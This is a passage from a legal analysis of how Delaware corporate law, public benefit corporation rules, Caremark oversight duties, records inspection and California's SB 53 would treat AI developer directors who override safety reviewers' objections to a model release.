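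The exception for knowing violations matters more now that California can enforce frontier safety frameworks. Directors who approve a release knowing that it breaches a firm limit in their company's framework may have knowingly caused the company to break the law. Neither exculpation nor the business judgment rule is likely to protect them.

### When directors have to defend the decision itself

In two situations the directors have to persuade the court, and in practice they can't do this without giving reasons.

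| Standard | When it usually applies | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Ordinary decisions | The plaintiff has to overcome the presumption |
| Enhanced scrutiny | Defences against a takeover; sales of control of the company | The directors have to show that they acted reasonably |
| Entire fairness | Conflicts of interest; cases where a plaintiff has overcome the presumption | The directors have to show that the decision was entirely fair to the company and its stockholders |

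Enhanced scrutiny grew out of two takeover cases, *Unocal* in 1985 and *Revlon* in 1986. *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court* (Thompson, 2025) places both in a short period of remarkable change in Delaware law. Directors who block a bidder must identify a threat to the company and show that their response was proportionate, while those who sell control must show that they reasonably sought the best value available. Courts look harder at these decisions because directors may be protecting their own jobs or favouring a particular buyer.

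A safety decision would trigger enhanced scrutiny only in unusual circumstances. If a developer's board rushed out a model to make the company too expensive for a hostile bidder, the release would be part of a takeover defence, and the directors would have to explain why that defence was reasonable. An ordinary launch to keep up with a competitor wouldn't trigger enhanced scrutiny.

Entire fairness is more demanding. Courts examine a transaction's financial terms and how it came about, including its timing and what the directors disclosed. They usually apply this standard when directors stand to gain something other stockholders don't. The Delaware Code defines a "material interest" as a benefit of this kind that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. Most of the financial pressure on an AI developer's directors falls outside this definition. A director with $50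 million of stock has a strong motive to approve a profitable release, but every stockholder benefits when the share price rises.

A bonus that the chief executive receives only if the model launches by December is different, because other stockholders don't get it. A contract that pays a director's own company only after the launch is different for the same reason. Two OpenAI directors run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers, but an ordinary customer relationship probably wouldn't be enough.

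Directors can also lack independence because someone else has power over them. *Determining the Likely Standard of Review Applicable to Board Decisions* (State of Delaware, 2014) quotes the test for a controlling stockholder, which is whether the directors "could not freely exercise their judgment".

Even a real conflict may not lead to a review for fairness. Under section 144, a court can't award damages or other relief because of a director's interest in a transaction if disinterested directors, knowing the important facts, approved it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most directors have a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the transaction. At a listed company such as Anthropic, courts presume that a director is disinterested if the board has found her independent under the stock exchange's rules and she isn't a party to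 the transaction. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut that presumption.

Entire fairness would also be an odd test for a dangerous release, since a court applying it decides whether the decision was fair to the company and its stockholders. A release that endangered the public but earned stockholders a large profit might pass.

### How the test changes at a public benefit corporation

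Delaware has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) since August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020). Directors of an ordinary corporation who stop a release for safety reasons should be able to say how this helps stockholders in the long run, which usually isn't difficult. PBC directors don't need to tie the decision to stockholders' interests in this way.

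Directors of a public benefit corporation can easily satisfy their duty to balance profit against other interests. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a balancing decision meets a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A plaintiff who shows that most sensible people would have withheld a model therefore still loses if some sensible person might have released it.

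Under Section 365, a director's failure to strike the right balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director has a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise. An ordinary exculpation provision would therefore cover the failure. Stock ownership alone doesn't create a conflict here unless it would do so at an ordinary corporation.

The people a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement, because directors owe them no duty under these provisions. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can bring such suits under section 367, or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, about 18,000 shares would qualify, which is a small holding for a pension fund. OpenAI is not yet listed, so its stockholders need 2%, which is worth about $15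 billion if the foundation's 26% stake is worth close to $200 billion. OpenAI's planned public offering would let far more people bring these suits.

There seems to be no well-known case of a court holding a PBC director liable for striking the wrong balance. The lack of such a case is weak evidence about how directors behave, because PBCs are fairly new, few stockholders of a private PBC can meet the ownership threshold to sue, and section 365 makes the claim hard to win. Stockholders who can sue may also be glad that the company put profit first.

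At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. Directors could satisfy this requirement with a general account of the company's safety work that never mentions an override.

### Who can hold a nonprofit's directors to account

The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders who could sue its directors. Its directors also owe duties of care and loyalty, but to the foundation and its charitable purpose. A director who voted on a release without reading anything might breach the duty of care. One who used the foundation's control over the business to increase the value of his own investments would breach the duty of loyalty.

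Courts generally defer to a charity's directors on whether an honest, informed decision was wise, much as they do to the directors of a business. Section 141 also applies to corporations without stock, unless their certificates provide otherwise. Members of OpenAI's SSC who rely in good faith on a report from the Safety Advisory Group should therefore have the same protection as directors of a business.

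State attorneys general are the main enforcers of charity directors' duties, because a charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They can investigate without owning stock, and they have no financial reason to prefer a profitable release. But each handles legal matters for a whole state, and someone has to tell them that a disagreement took place. Elon Musk's failed suit shows how hard it can be for even a major donor to challenge a nonprofit's leaders.

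### The biology model at three companies

Suppose the reviewers advise against releasing the biology model. The directors read the advice but vote to release the model anyway because they expect large sales and think the danger is small.

At an ordinary Delaware corporation, a stockholder's suit would probably fail at an early stage because the directors read the report and had a rational business purpose. Unless they had a conflict of interest or knew that the release was illegal, the court wouldn't ask whether their decision was right. If they had never asked for the report, their defense would be weaker, but the exculpation provision would probably still protect them from damages.

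Anthropic's directors would probably win too. They are allowed to consider revenue as one part of the PBC balance, and need only show that their decision was informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, probably meets the Delaware Code's definition of a controlling stockholder, but this matters only if the trust gains something from the release that other stockholders don't. Its trustees have no financial stake. The founders own stock, but they would profit from the release in the same way as other stockholders. Stockholders could fairly easily meet the threshold for a suit, but would find it very hard to win.

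OpenAI's directors face a legal risk that the others don't, because their reason included sales and the PBC's certificate allows them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Their motive could decide the case, whereas the court in *Van Gorkom* treated the directors' motives as irrelevant because nobody had alleged bad faith. A director who knew about the restriction and still voted for financial reasons has arguably shown a conscious disregard for her responsibilities, which would defeat both the business judgment rule and exculpation.

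No court appears to have tested a rule like this, and OpenAI's directors would have several defences. They could say they considered sales only because revenue pays for work on the mission. They could also invoke section 365, which protects informed and disinterested decisions about the PBC balance. A plaintiff would answer that section 365 doesn't apply because the certificate removes that balance from safety decisions. The plaintiff's argument seems stronger, since the mission-only rule would add very little if section 365 still applied.

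Investors might challenge the rule excluding their financial interests if the board halted a profitable model. Delaware lets a certificate regulate directors' powers only in ways that don't conflict with state law, and section 365 requires PBC directors to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. Investors could claim that the rule is therefore invalid. OpenAI could reply that the law requires a balance across the whole business, not in every decision. That reply is probably strong enough, particularly because Delaware's attorney general negotiated the arrangement and investors can read the certificate.

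OpenAI's agreements with the states also provide more grounds for a challenge. Section 144's protections for conflicted transactions do not prevent anyone from seeking a court order on the ground that an act violated the company's certificate or an agreement with a government authority. If executives released a model after the SSC had ordered a halt, the central issue would be whether they had the authority to do so. The state could argue that they lacked that authority without asking a judge to decide whether the model was dangerous.

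### Does the deference go too far?

The case for deference is stronger than critics of AI companies sometimes allow. Safety reviewers can be wrong or, as with Astra, unable to rule a danger out. A judge who knows that a release went badly would be tempted to think the danger had been obvious. Deference also protects cautious directors, who don't have to prove that a model was dangerous if they delay it on thin evidence and lose billions in sales. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, in *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case* (2006), welcomed the Disney ruling as a sign that Delaware's judges had remained "unrattled" by public controversy. Directors deciding about AI models will probably also need judges who can withstand such controversy.

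The usual reasons for courts to defer to directors assume that the people who can sue are the people harmed by a bad decision. Stockholders can spread their money across many companies and may reasonably want each one to take risks. Someone who dies in an attack that a model made possible had no say in the risk and no share of the profit. The stockholders who could sue over the model's release may have wanted it, and even they would struggle to win unless the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or knowingly broke the law. When directors override a safety review to take more risk, the complaint that courts provide almost no review of the merits is largely correct.

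A requirement to record reasons would give a court better evidence of whether the directors understood the advice and acted on permitted grounds. It would also leave the decision about whether a model is safe with the board. Letting judges make that decision would be a poor remedy, since they are less qualified than either the reviewers or the directors. At most companies, the record would pose little risk to honest directors, because Delaware law already lets them disagree with their experts. OpenAI's directors would have to be more careful, since a mention of quarterly revenue in the minutes could be the best evidence against them.

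## When are directors liable for failing to oversee safety?

Directors can be liable if they never tried to set up a system that would bring safety problems to the board, or if they knew of a serious warning and consciously ignored it. In both cases the plaintiff has to prove bad faith, and most claims fail before trial. If an AI developer's chief executive overrides the safety reviewers without telling the board, a stockholder can still ask why the directors didn't know.

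It is much less certain that the duty covers a release that is dangerous but legal.

### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state laws. Allen (1996) only had to decide whether to approve a settlement of the stockholders' suit, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, but his opinion became the standard account of what the duty requires of boards. He thought a board should satisfy itself that important information would reach it in time. He left the level of detail to the directors, since nobody can know everything that happens at a large company.

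The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million after employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. The court recognised two kinds of claim. In a missing-system claim, the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls. In an ignored-warning claim, they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it or act on the information it produced. For both, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties, as Compliance Week explains.

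AmSouth's directors won because the board had funded compliance, set up procedures for it and received periodic reports. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) notes the court's view that good oversight won't always stop employees from breaking the law.

A claim that directors failed to oversee safety depends on bad faith, so it falls under the duty of loyalty, and an exculpation provision doesn't protect them. But a director who carelessly sets up a poor system hasn't acted in bad faith.

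Plaintiffs also face a procedural obstacle. The claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder usually has to show that most directors couldn't decide impartially whether to sue, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The stockholder needs specific facts to show this before the court allows access to witnesses and internal emails. Many plaintiffs lose at this point because they have to admit that the board had some system. In 2015, a court dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors over a failure in which people had died, because the plaintiffs were arguing that GM should have had a better system.

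### Blue Bell's minutes

Blue Bell Creameries made ice cream and little else. Its products infected eight people with listeria bacteria, and three of them died. In 2015 the company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then needed a rescue investment that diluted its stockholders, one of whom sued.

Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, compared what managers knew with what the board's minutes contained:

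| Board meeting | What managers knew | What the minutes contained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory had twice reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant that month | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | There had been more positive tests, and three tests for other bacteria were far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from an environmental regulator |
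| September 2014 | Positive listeria tests were continuing, with ten over the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |

The lower court dismissed the oversight claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and managers who regularly briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought the plaintiff was complaining about how well the company's oversight system worked rather than whether it had one.

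The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Complying with food regulations showed only that managers were following certain rules. Briefings on operations didn't count as an oversight system either, because managers at every company tell the board something about operations. Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company that depended on customers trusting its one main product.

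The court drew these conclusions largely from what the minutes left out. It also had to draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favor, because the case had not yet gone to trial. It sent the case back so that the plaintiff could gather more evidence, without finding any director liable.

An AI developer with a board safety committee could still have part of Blue Bell's problem if executives choose what the committee hears. A minute saying that a model "performed well in safety evaluations" would then be no more useful than the one about the sanitation audit. Anthropic's reported practice of sending reviewers' feedback to the board would be a better defence, because it doesn't depend on an executive deciding to mention an objection.

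### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus. The plane's larger engines tended to tip the nose up, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, which could easily fail, and Boeing didn't properly explain the software to pilots or regulators. A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

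According to *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), Boeing's board had five standing committees, but none was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. Boeing's main internal process for safety complaints had no link to the board. In 2018 a manager at the 737 factory wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. Some such complaints reached senior managers, but none reached the directors.

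These are the stockholders' allegations, which Zurn had to accept at this stage, though she found that the company's documents supported them. The documents also gave a detailed picture of the months between the crashes:

- A week after the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emailed the directors that the fleet was safe. He didn't mention the software.
- On 12 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software. Muilenburg told the directors that this was false.
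- On 23 November the board held its first call about the crash. Attendance was optional and nobody took minutes.
- In December the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash.
- In February the board decided to delay any investigation of its own until regulators had finished theirs. The second crash happened less than two weeks later.

Zurn allowed both kinds of claim to proceed. She reasoned that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety, and that even if Boeing's general risk reports counted as one, the directors had ignored the first crash. They had learned about the suspected cause from the press and accepted Muilenburg's assurances without asking for evidence.

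She also found unusually direct evidence that directors knew they had fallen short. After the second crash, one director, Arthur Collins, proposed by email that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. He recalled that another company where he had been a director began every board meeting with product safety. Zurn treated this as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing. That seems a little harsh on Collins, who was trying to fix the problem, and one email is limited evidence of what his colleagues knew months earlier. But David Calhoun, the lead director, had also falsely told newspapers that the board met "very, very quickly" after the first crash, so he presumably knew what good oversight looked like.

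The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, and a judge approved the settlement, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing, Carrier Management (2021) reported. The settlement was about 1% of what the crisis had cost Boeing by 2020, which the company estimated at $22.5 billion or more.

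The reforms in the settlement may matter more. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, an account by the stockholders' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, lists a requirement that Boeing's chief safety officer report to a board committee. Under an equivalent rule, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would report directly to the SSC, even if the chief executive objected.

### Officers have to pass warnings upward

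Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that executives owe this duty too. This matters because an executive makes the release decision at most developers. The defendant, David Fairhurst, was the company's head of human resources. His department allegedly ignored complaints of sexual harassment, and he had committed harassment himself.

An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather the information needed for the job and to address serious warnings or report them upward. The duty normally covers only the officer's own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company, but an especially serious warning may require an officer to speak up about another area. Morris James (2024) notes that a later case, about a company's falling sales, confirmed that claims against officers also require bad faith.

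Suppose the officer in charge of safety review at a developer advises against releasing the biology model, and the chief executive releases it anyway. The officer may have met the duty to report by warning a superior. But Laster described a duty to report to "the CEO and the board", so the officer would be safer making sure the directors also heard. No ruling seems to deal with an officer whose warning the chief executive has already rejected, so this reasoning extends the McDonald's case.

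Stockholders can have difficulty suing an officer who ignored a warning. Boeing's stockholders lost their claims against its officers because they hadn't shown that the board was unable to decide for itself whether to sue.

### A dangerous release may be only a business risk

Both courts mentioned that food and aircraft are heavily regulated. Delaware's judges have been much less willing to hold directors responsible for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. For instance, Citigroup's directors won a case about billions of dollars in losses on risky mortgages. Companies are not allowed to break the law deliberately, but they make money by taking risks, and the business judgment rule leaves decisions about those risks to their directors.

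The clearest example for a technology company is SolarWinds, a software firm whose alleged security weaknesses led to a cyberattack on its customers. The court dismissed the stockholders' suit. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the National Association of Corporate Directors, explains that the court saw cybersecurity as a business risk, and thought a failure to oversee such a risk could support a claim only if it broke the law. The board had also assigned responsibility for cybersecurity. On this reading, directors who failed to monitor the danger of an AI release that broke no law would normally not be liable.

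Harvard's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* reads the law more broadly. It argues that the duty can cover a risk outside the law if the company depends extraordinarily on the relevant part of its business, the risk is widespread, and non-binding industry rules indicate that the company should act. An AI developer could meet all three conditions, especially if it has signed the White House accord. But the article cites the SolarWinds decision to support this test, and that support is weak because the directors won the case.

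The broader reading has better support elsewhere. In *Marchand*, Strine described a duty to monitor a company's "operational viability" and financial performance as well as its legal compliance. Laster referred to warnings that a company would "suffer harm", without limiting them to harm from illegal acts. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that since *Marchand* the duty has grown with the importance of the risk. But these are general statements, and the courts in *Marchand* and *Boeing* didn't need to decide what would happen without regulation, so the narrower reading is the safer prediction for now.

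Most of the recent writing on AI and the oversight duty is about companies that use AI, not companies that build it. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns boards about tools that make errors their users can't detect. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) recommends regular reports to the board and reliable ways to raise problems when AI affects safety or compliance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that courts would examine the directors' efforts to understand the system's role, not the quality of the algorithm. This advice should apply more strongly to a developer, whose models are its main product. A court could ask whether the directors had a dependable way to learn that the reviewers thought the biology model was unsafe, without having to decide whether the reviewers were right.

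A developer's directors might argue that catastrophic misuse isn't "mission critical" in Blue Bell's sense. People stop buying ice cream that makes them ill, but a model's customers may keep paying for it even if it could help somebody else build a weapon. Zurn's opinion in Boeing weakens this argument, because she included suffering by "the public at large" among the harms that can follow from poor safety oversight. Boeing's losses came from regulators, prosecutors and lawsuits as well as lost orders. Directors of OpenAI or Anthropic would also find it awkward to deny that safety was central to companies whose stated missions depend on it.

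### When a company's own policy becomes law

California's SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework enforceable, so some safety failures could become matters of legal compliance rather than business risk. A board with no way to learn whether the company follows its framework would then be failing to monitor compliance with a law about its main product. Blue Bell's directors allegedly failed in a similar way.

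This argument is not settled law. As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk of any kind, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

The argument seems fairly strong for a missing-system claim. The original *Caremark* case involved state laws as well as federal ones, so it shouldn't matter that SB 53 is a California law. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) lists the internal governance practices SB 53 requires among a developer's duties. Directors might say these practices are management's job, but *Marchand* suggests that compliance by managers doesn't replace monitoring by the board.

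The argument is weaker for many overrides, because whether an override breaks the law depends on what the framework promised. If releasing the biology model breached a fixed limit, directors who knowingly approved it would face a claim that doesn't depend on the oversight duty. Robert Rhee, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, treats knowingly breaking the law and failing to oversee as separate forms of bad faith. If the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, the directors can call the same release a business risk. Vague commitments would therefore give a board fewer legal obligations to monitor.

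A plaintiff would also have to show that the breach caused the company a loss. SB 53's small penalties would hardly justify a suit. The larger losses would come after an accident, and the directors could argue that the model would have caused the same harm even if the company had followed its framework.

### What an override record would prove

An override record could help either side, depending on who saw it and what it contained. The table assumes that the biology model later causes serious harm and that the oversight duty covers the release.

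| What the company's files contain | Missing-system claim | Ignored-warning claim |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that anyone told the directors of the objection | Helps the plaintiff | Hard to prove that the directors knew |
| A record that executives kept from the directors | Helps the plaintiff more, since a written warning existed and never reached the board | Hard to prove against the directors, but easier against the chief executive |
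| A record the directors read, with reasons that answer the objection | Helps the directors | Proves that they knew, but also that they responded |
| A record the directors read, with no real answer to the objection | Helps the directors, because the warning reached them | Helps the plaintiff |

The last two rows matter most to directors deciding whether to ask for a record. What directors knew is often the hardest part of an ignored-warning claim to prove, and a signed record would give the plaintiff that proof. But rejecting a warning is different from ignoring it. Directors might write that the reviewers had tested an older version of the safeguards, that engineers had since fixed the weakness, and that the company would withdraw the model if monitoring showed misuse. They could be wrong on every point and still have acted in good faith. A record saying "objection noted, launch to proceed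 as planned" would be much harder to defend.

The McDonald's case shows how a written response can help. In 2019 Fairhurst and two colleagues sent a board committee a memo describing what the company was doing about harassment, including new training and a review of its policy. Laster thought Fairhurst's part in the response might limit the claim against him to the period before it. But Fairhurst lost his job over another incident later that year, so Laster couldn't settle the question at such an early stage of the case.

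Having no record can also hurt directors. Boeing gave the stockholders more than 44,100 documents before they filed their complaint, and Zurn held that it was reasonable to infer that evidence helpful to the directors didn't exist if it wasn't in those documents. If a director had questioned Muilenburg in a private, unrecorded conversation, it wouldn't have helped the director at that stage. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore advises boards to document their safety oversight in a form they can show to stockholders.

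Lawyers who write about AI disagree more in emphasis than in substance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, argues that thorough safety documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. In *Operational AI Washing*, Coleman, King and Janvier (2026) call the board record both the plaintiff's main means of attack and the company's main defense. Their subject is companies that exaggerate their use of AI, but the description also fits safety overrides. The claim in *Catastrophic Liability* is right about developers that can give good reasons for what they did, but it is less reassuring for a board whose reasons for overriding its reviewers would look bad in court.

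Directors of such a board would be safer receiving safety objections and answering them properly than choosing not to hear them. Keeping objections from the directors would make it harder to prove that they ignored warnings, but the decision to do so would be strong evidence that they failed to set up an oversight system.

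## Who could read the record, and does that discourage writing it?

An override record can help or hurt directors in court only if someone produces it there. Stockholders, opponents in a lawsuit, officials and employees can each get some of a company's documents, though nobody outside an AI developer is automatically entitled to read an override record. Their chances of getting one depend mainly on whether it reached the board and whether they already have grounds for suspicion.

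### What stockholders can demand

Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets any stockholder inspect certain company documents, and one Anthropic share is enough. The stockholder must send a written demand under oath that states a purpose and describes the documents. Investigating possible misconduct by directors is an acceptable purpose if there is a "credible basis" for suspecting it. This is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, the stockholder can go to the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes.

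Delaware's legislature narrowed this right in March 2025 because demands had multiplied, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). The old law didn't define the "books and records" that stockholders could see. Courts started with formal board documents and sometimes added emails, though Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) describes informal materials as the exception even then. The new text applies to demands made after 17 February 2025 (Goodwin, 2025). It lists nine kinds of document, including minutes of board and committee meetings, records of any action the directors took, and materials they received "in connection with actions taken".

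For the biology model, a stockholder's chances would depend on where the override record went.

| What happened to the record | What a stockholder could probably get |
|---|---|
| Directors received it and voted on the release | The record, as board material |
| Directors received it but took no action | Uncertain, because the law covers materials connected with an action |
| Directors discussed the override at a meeting that has no minutes | Other documents that convey what the minutes would have |
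| The chief executive kept it, and directors never saw it | Nothing, without proof of a compelling need |

A committee that reads an objection and does nothing may therefore leave stockholders with less to inspect than one that votes.

OpenAI's SSC belongs to the foundation, which is the parent of OpenAI's PBC. Section 220 lets stockholders inspect the records of a company's subsidiaries but not those of its parent, so an investor in the PBC probably couldn't demand the committee's minutes. As a PBC stockholder, the foundation could demand the PBC board's papers.

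Directors have a broader right than stockholders. They can examine any corporate records for a purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company has to prove that their purpose is improper. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano don't have this right at the PBC because they aren't on its board, but their colleagues who sit on both boards do.

If a board has no minutes of a meeting, the court can order the company to produce their "functional equivalent". Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, took this to mean documents that contain substantially the same information and would lead a reader to substantially the same conclusions. A director's detailed notes of the release meeting might qualify. A contested case could go differently. Unation, an events platform, never sent a lawyer to defend itself, so its former chief executive won nearly everything he asked for.

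Informal messages are much harder to get. Zeberkiewicz, who helped draft the amendments, and Mammarella (2025) explain that a stockholder who wants emails or texts must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the messages are necessary.

Mitchell (2026) applied that test in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, a case involving a payroll software company that had agreed to a $12.3 billion takeover. Dayforce had told its stockholders about discussions its directors held in closed sessions, but the stockholders who sued said the minutes recorded only that the board had gone into a closed session. Magistrate Mitchell agreed that this gave them grounds to investigate, but refused them the directors' emails and notes because they hadn't proved that these existed and were essential. They did get the financial forecasts that the board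 had reviewed.

This was a magistrate's report, which the parties could challenge, but a stockholder also failed to get extra records in *Mu v. GenScript Corporation*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case. An override record in the board's papers would be like Dayforce's forecasts, while a text exchange in which two directors explained why they distrusted the reviewers would be like the emails.

The Delaware Supreme Court has made the first step somewhat easier. In March 2026 a divided court allowed stockholders to rely on sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, on events that occurred after they made their demand (A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). The hearsay can include press reports based on confidential sources, according to McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands*. A well-sourced article about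 reviewers who had opposed a launch might therefore be enough for a stockholder to obtain the board's papers on that launch.

The company can still require the stockholder to keep those papers confidential. It can also require any resulting complaint to incorporate everything the company produced, so that the stockholder can't quote the reviewers' objection and leave out the directors' answer.

### Lawsuits that reach discovery

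Section 220's limits don't restrict discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the evidence at the *Musk v. Altman* trial included emails, diary entries and sometimes embarrassing texts.

A court can order someone to hand over even a message designed to disappear. Musk's lawyers learned from Ilya Sutskever's testimony that they could still obtain a memo that MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) called "self-deleting." A magistrate ordered Sutskever to produce it. The trial judge upheld the order and noted that OpenAI's board had reviewed the memo before dismissing Altman, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

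Discovery is powerful but comes late, and many suits against directors end before it starts. People who don't own stock can also use it if they have a claim of their own. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If that suit reaches discovery, the coalition's lawyers will presumably look for documents in which reviewers warned of a danger and executives went ahead, because those would be the best evidence of what the companies knew.

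### Officials, auditors and investors

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can investigate OpenAI because they supervise its nonprofit parent, but the restructuring agreements don't require OpenAI to send them override records routinely. California's attorney general could also ask for an override record while investigating a breach of SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's AI Office is more likely to read the full reasoning, since it can request documents to check compliance. All these officials would still need a reason to ask about a particular model.

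The terms of the audit determine what an external auditor can read. An auditor with access to the decision files would normally have to keep the details confidential.

Investors have a weaker claim to the record than they might expect. American securities law requires listed companies to make certain disclosures and forbids statements that mislead investors, including by omission, but it does not make companies publish every important fact. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight mechanisms. Anthropic could repeat this general warning every year without mentioning an override.

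A more specific promise carries more legal risk. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If Anthropic later released the biology model over its reviewers' objections, and the override record gave a quarterly sales target as the reason, investors who lost money might claim that Amodei had misled them.

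Investors would have trouble winning. Anthropic could call his words a statement of intent that was sincere when he made it, and a later override wouldn't prove otherwise. The case would be stronger if Anthropic repeated the promise after the override. Federal law would also normally keep investors from obtaining the record through discovery until their suit survived a motion to dismiss.

### Employees who report an override

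Reviewers already know what they advised, so they may need the record less than anyone else. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most safety reviewers. A developer can't punish them for reporting to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

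These conditions leave out some overrides. If the company's framework permits an override, the reviewer would have to rely on the danger itself. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists among the people an employee can safely report to.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report. A reviewer could use this channel to get an objection to the board without going through the chief executive, but a quarterly report could easily arrive after the model's release.

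An override record would make such a report easier to investigate. The reviewer could tell the attorney general that the document exists and roughly when the executive signed it, and leave investigators to obtain it. Without the record, she would have to describe a conversation that the executive may remember differently.

### What sending it to a lawyer protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. It protects the communications but not the facts in them.

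Suppose the lead reviewer emails the general counsel that the biology model helped 14 of 20 novices complete a dangerous laboratory step, and asks whether a release would violate the company's framework. The company can probably withhold the email under attorney-client privilege, but it can't use the privilege to withhold the test results or to stop a plaintiff's lawyer from asking the reviewer under oath how many novices succeeded. Nor does a memo written to help executives decide on a release become privileged just because someone copies a lawyer.

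Stockholders can also sometimes get privileged documents if they show good cause under the Garner test. Morris James notes that the Delaware Supreme Court used this test in a case about Wal-Mart and that the Court of Chancery applied it to Lululemon in 2015.

Privilege can also work against directors. If the only explanation of their decision is in a lawyer's memo, they have to give up the privilege to use it as evidence that they took the objection seriously. They would do better to put their reasons in an ordinary business record and keep the legal advice in a separate document.

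### Would people write less, or write for the court?

A reviewer who expects a hostile lawyer to read her memo may replace "this could help someone kill thousands of people" with "further evaluation is advisable". An executive may record the reason that sounds best and give the real one only by phone. The directors would then learn less from a complete file than from a frank conversation.

Lawyers don't generally advise boards to keep matters out of the record. Renck (2026), in *Another "Minute About Minutes"*, tells boards to treat their agendas, slides and minutes as possible evidence and to record important matters in more detail than trivial ones. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, companies with thorough and consistent board documents should benefit most from the new limits on inspection. This advice offers some reassurance that a duty to record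 reasons wouldn't leave the file empty, but less that the record would be candid, because both articles encourage boards to write with litigation in mind.

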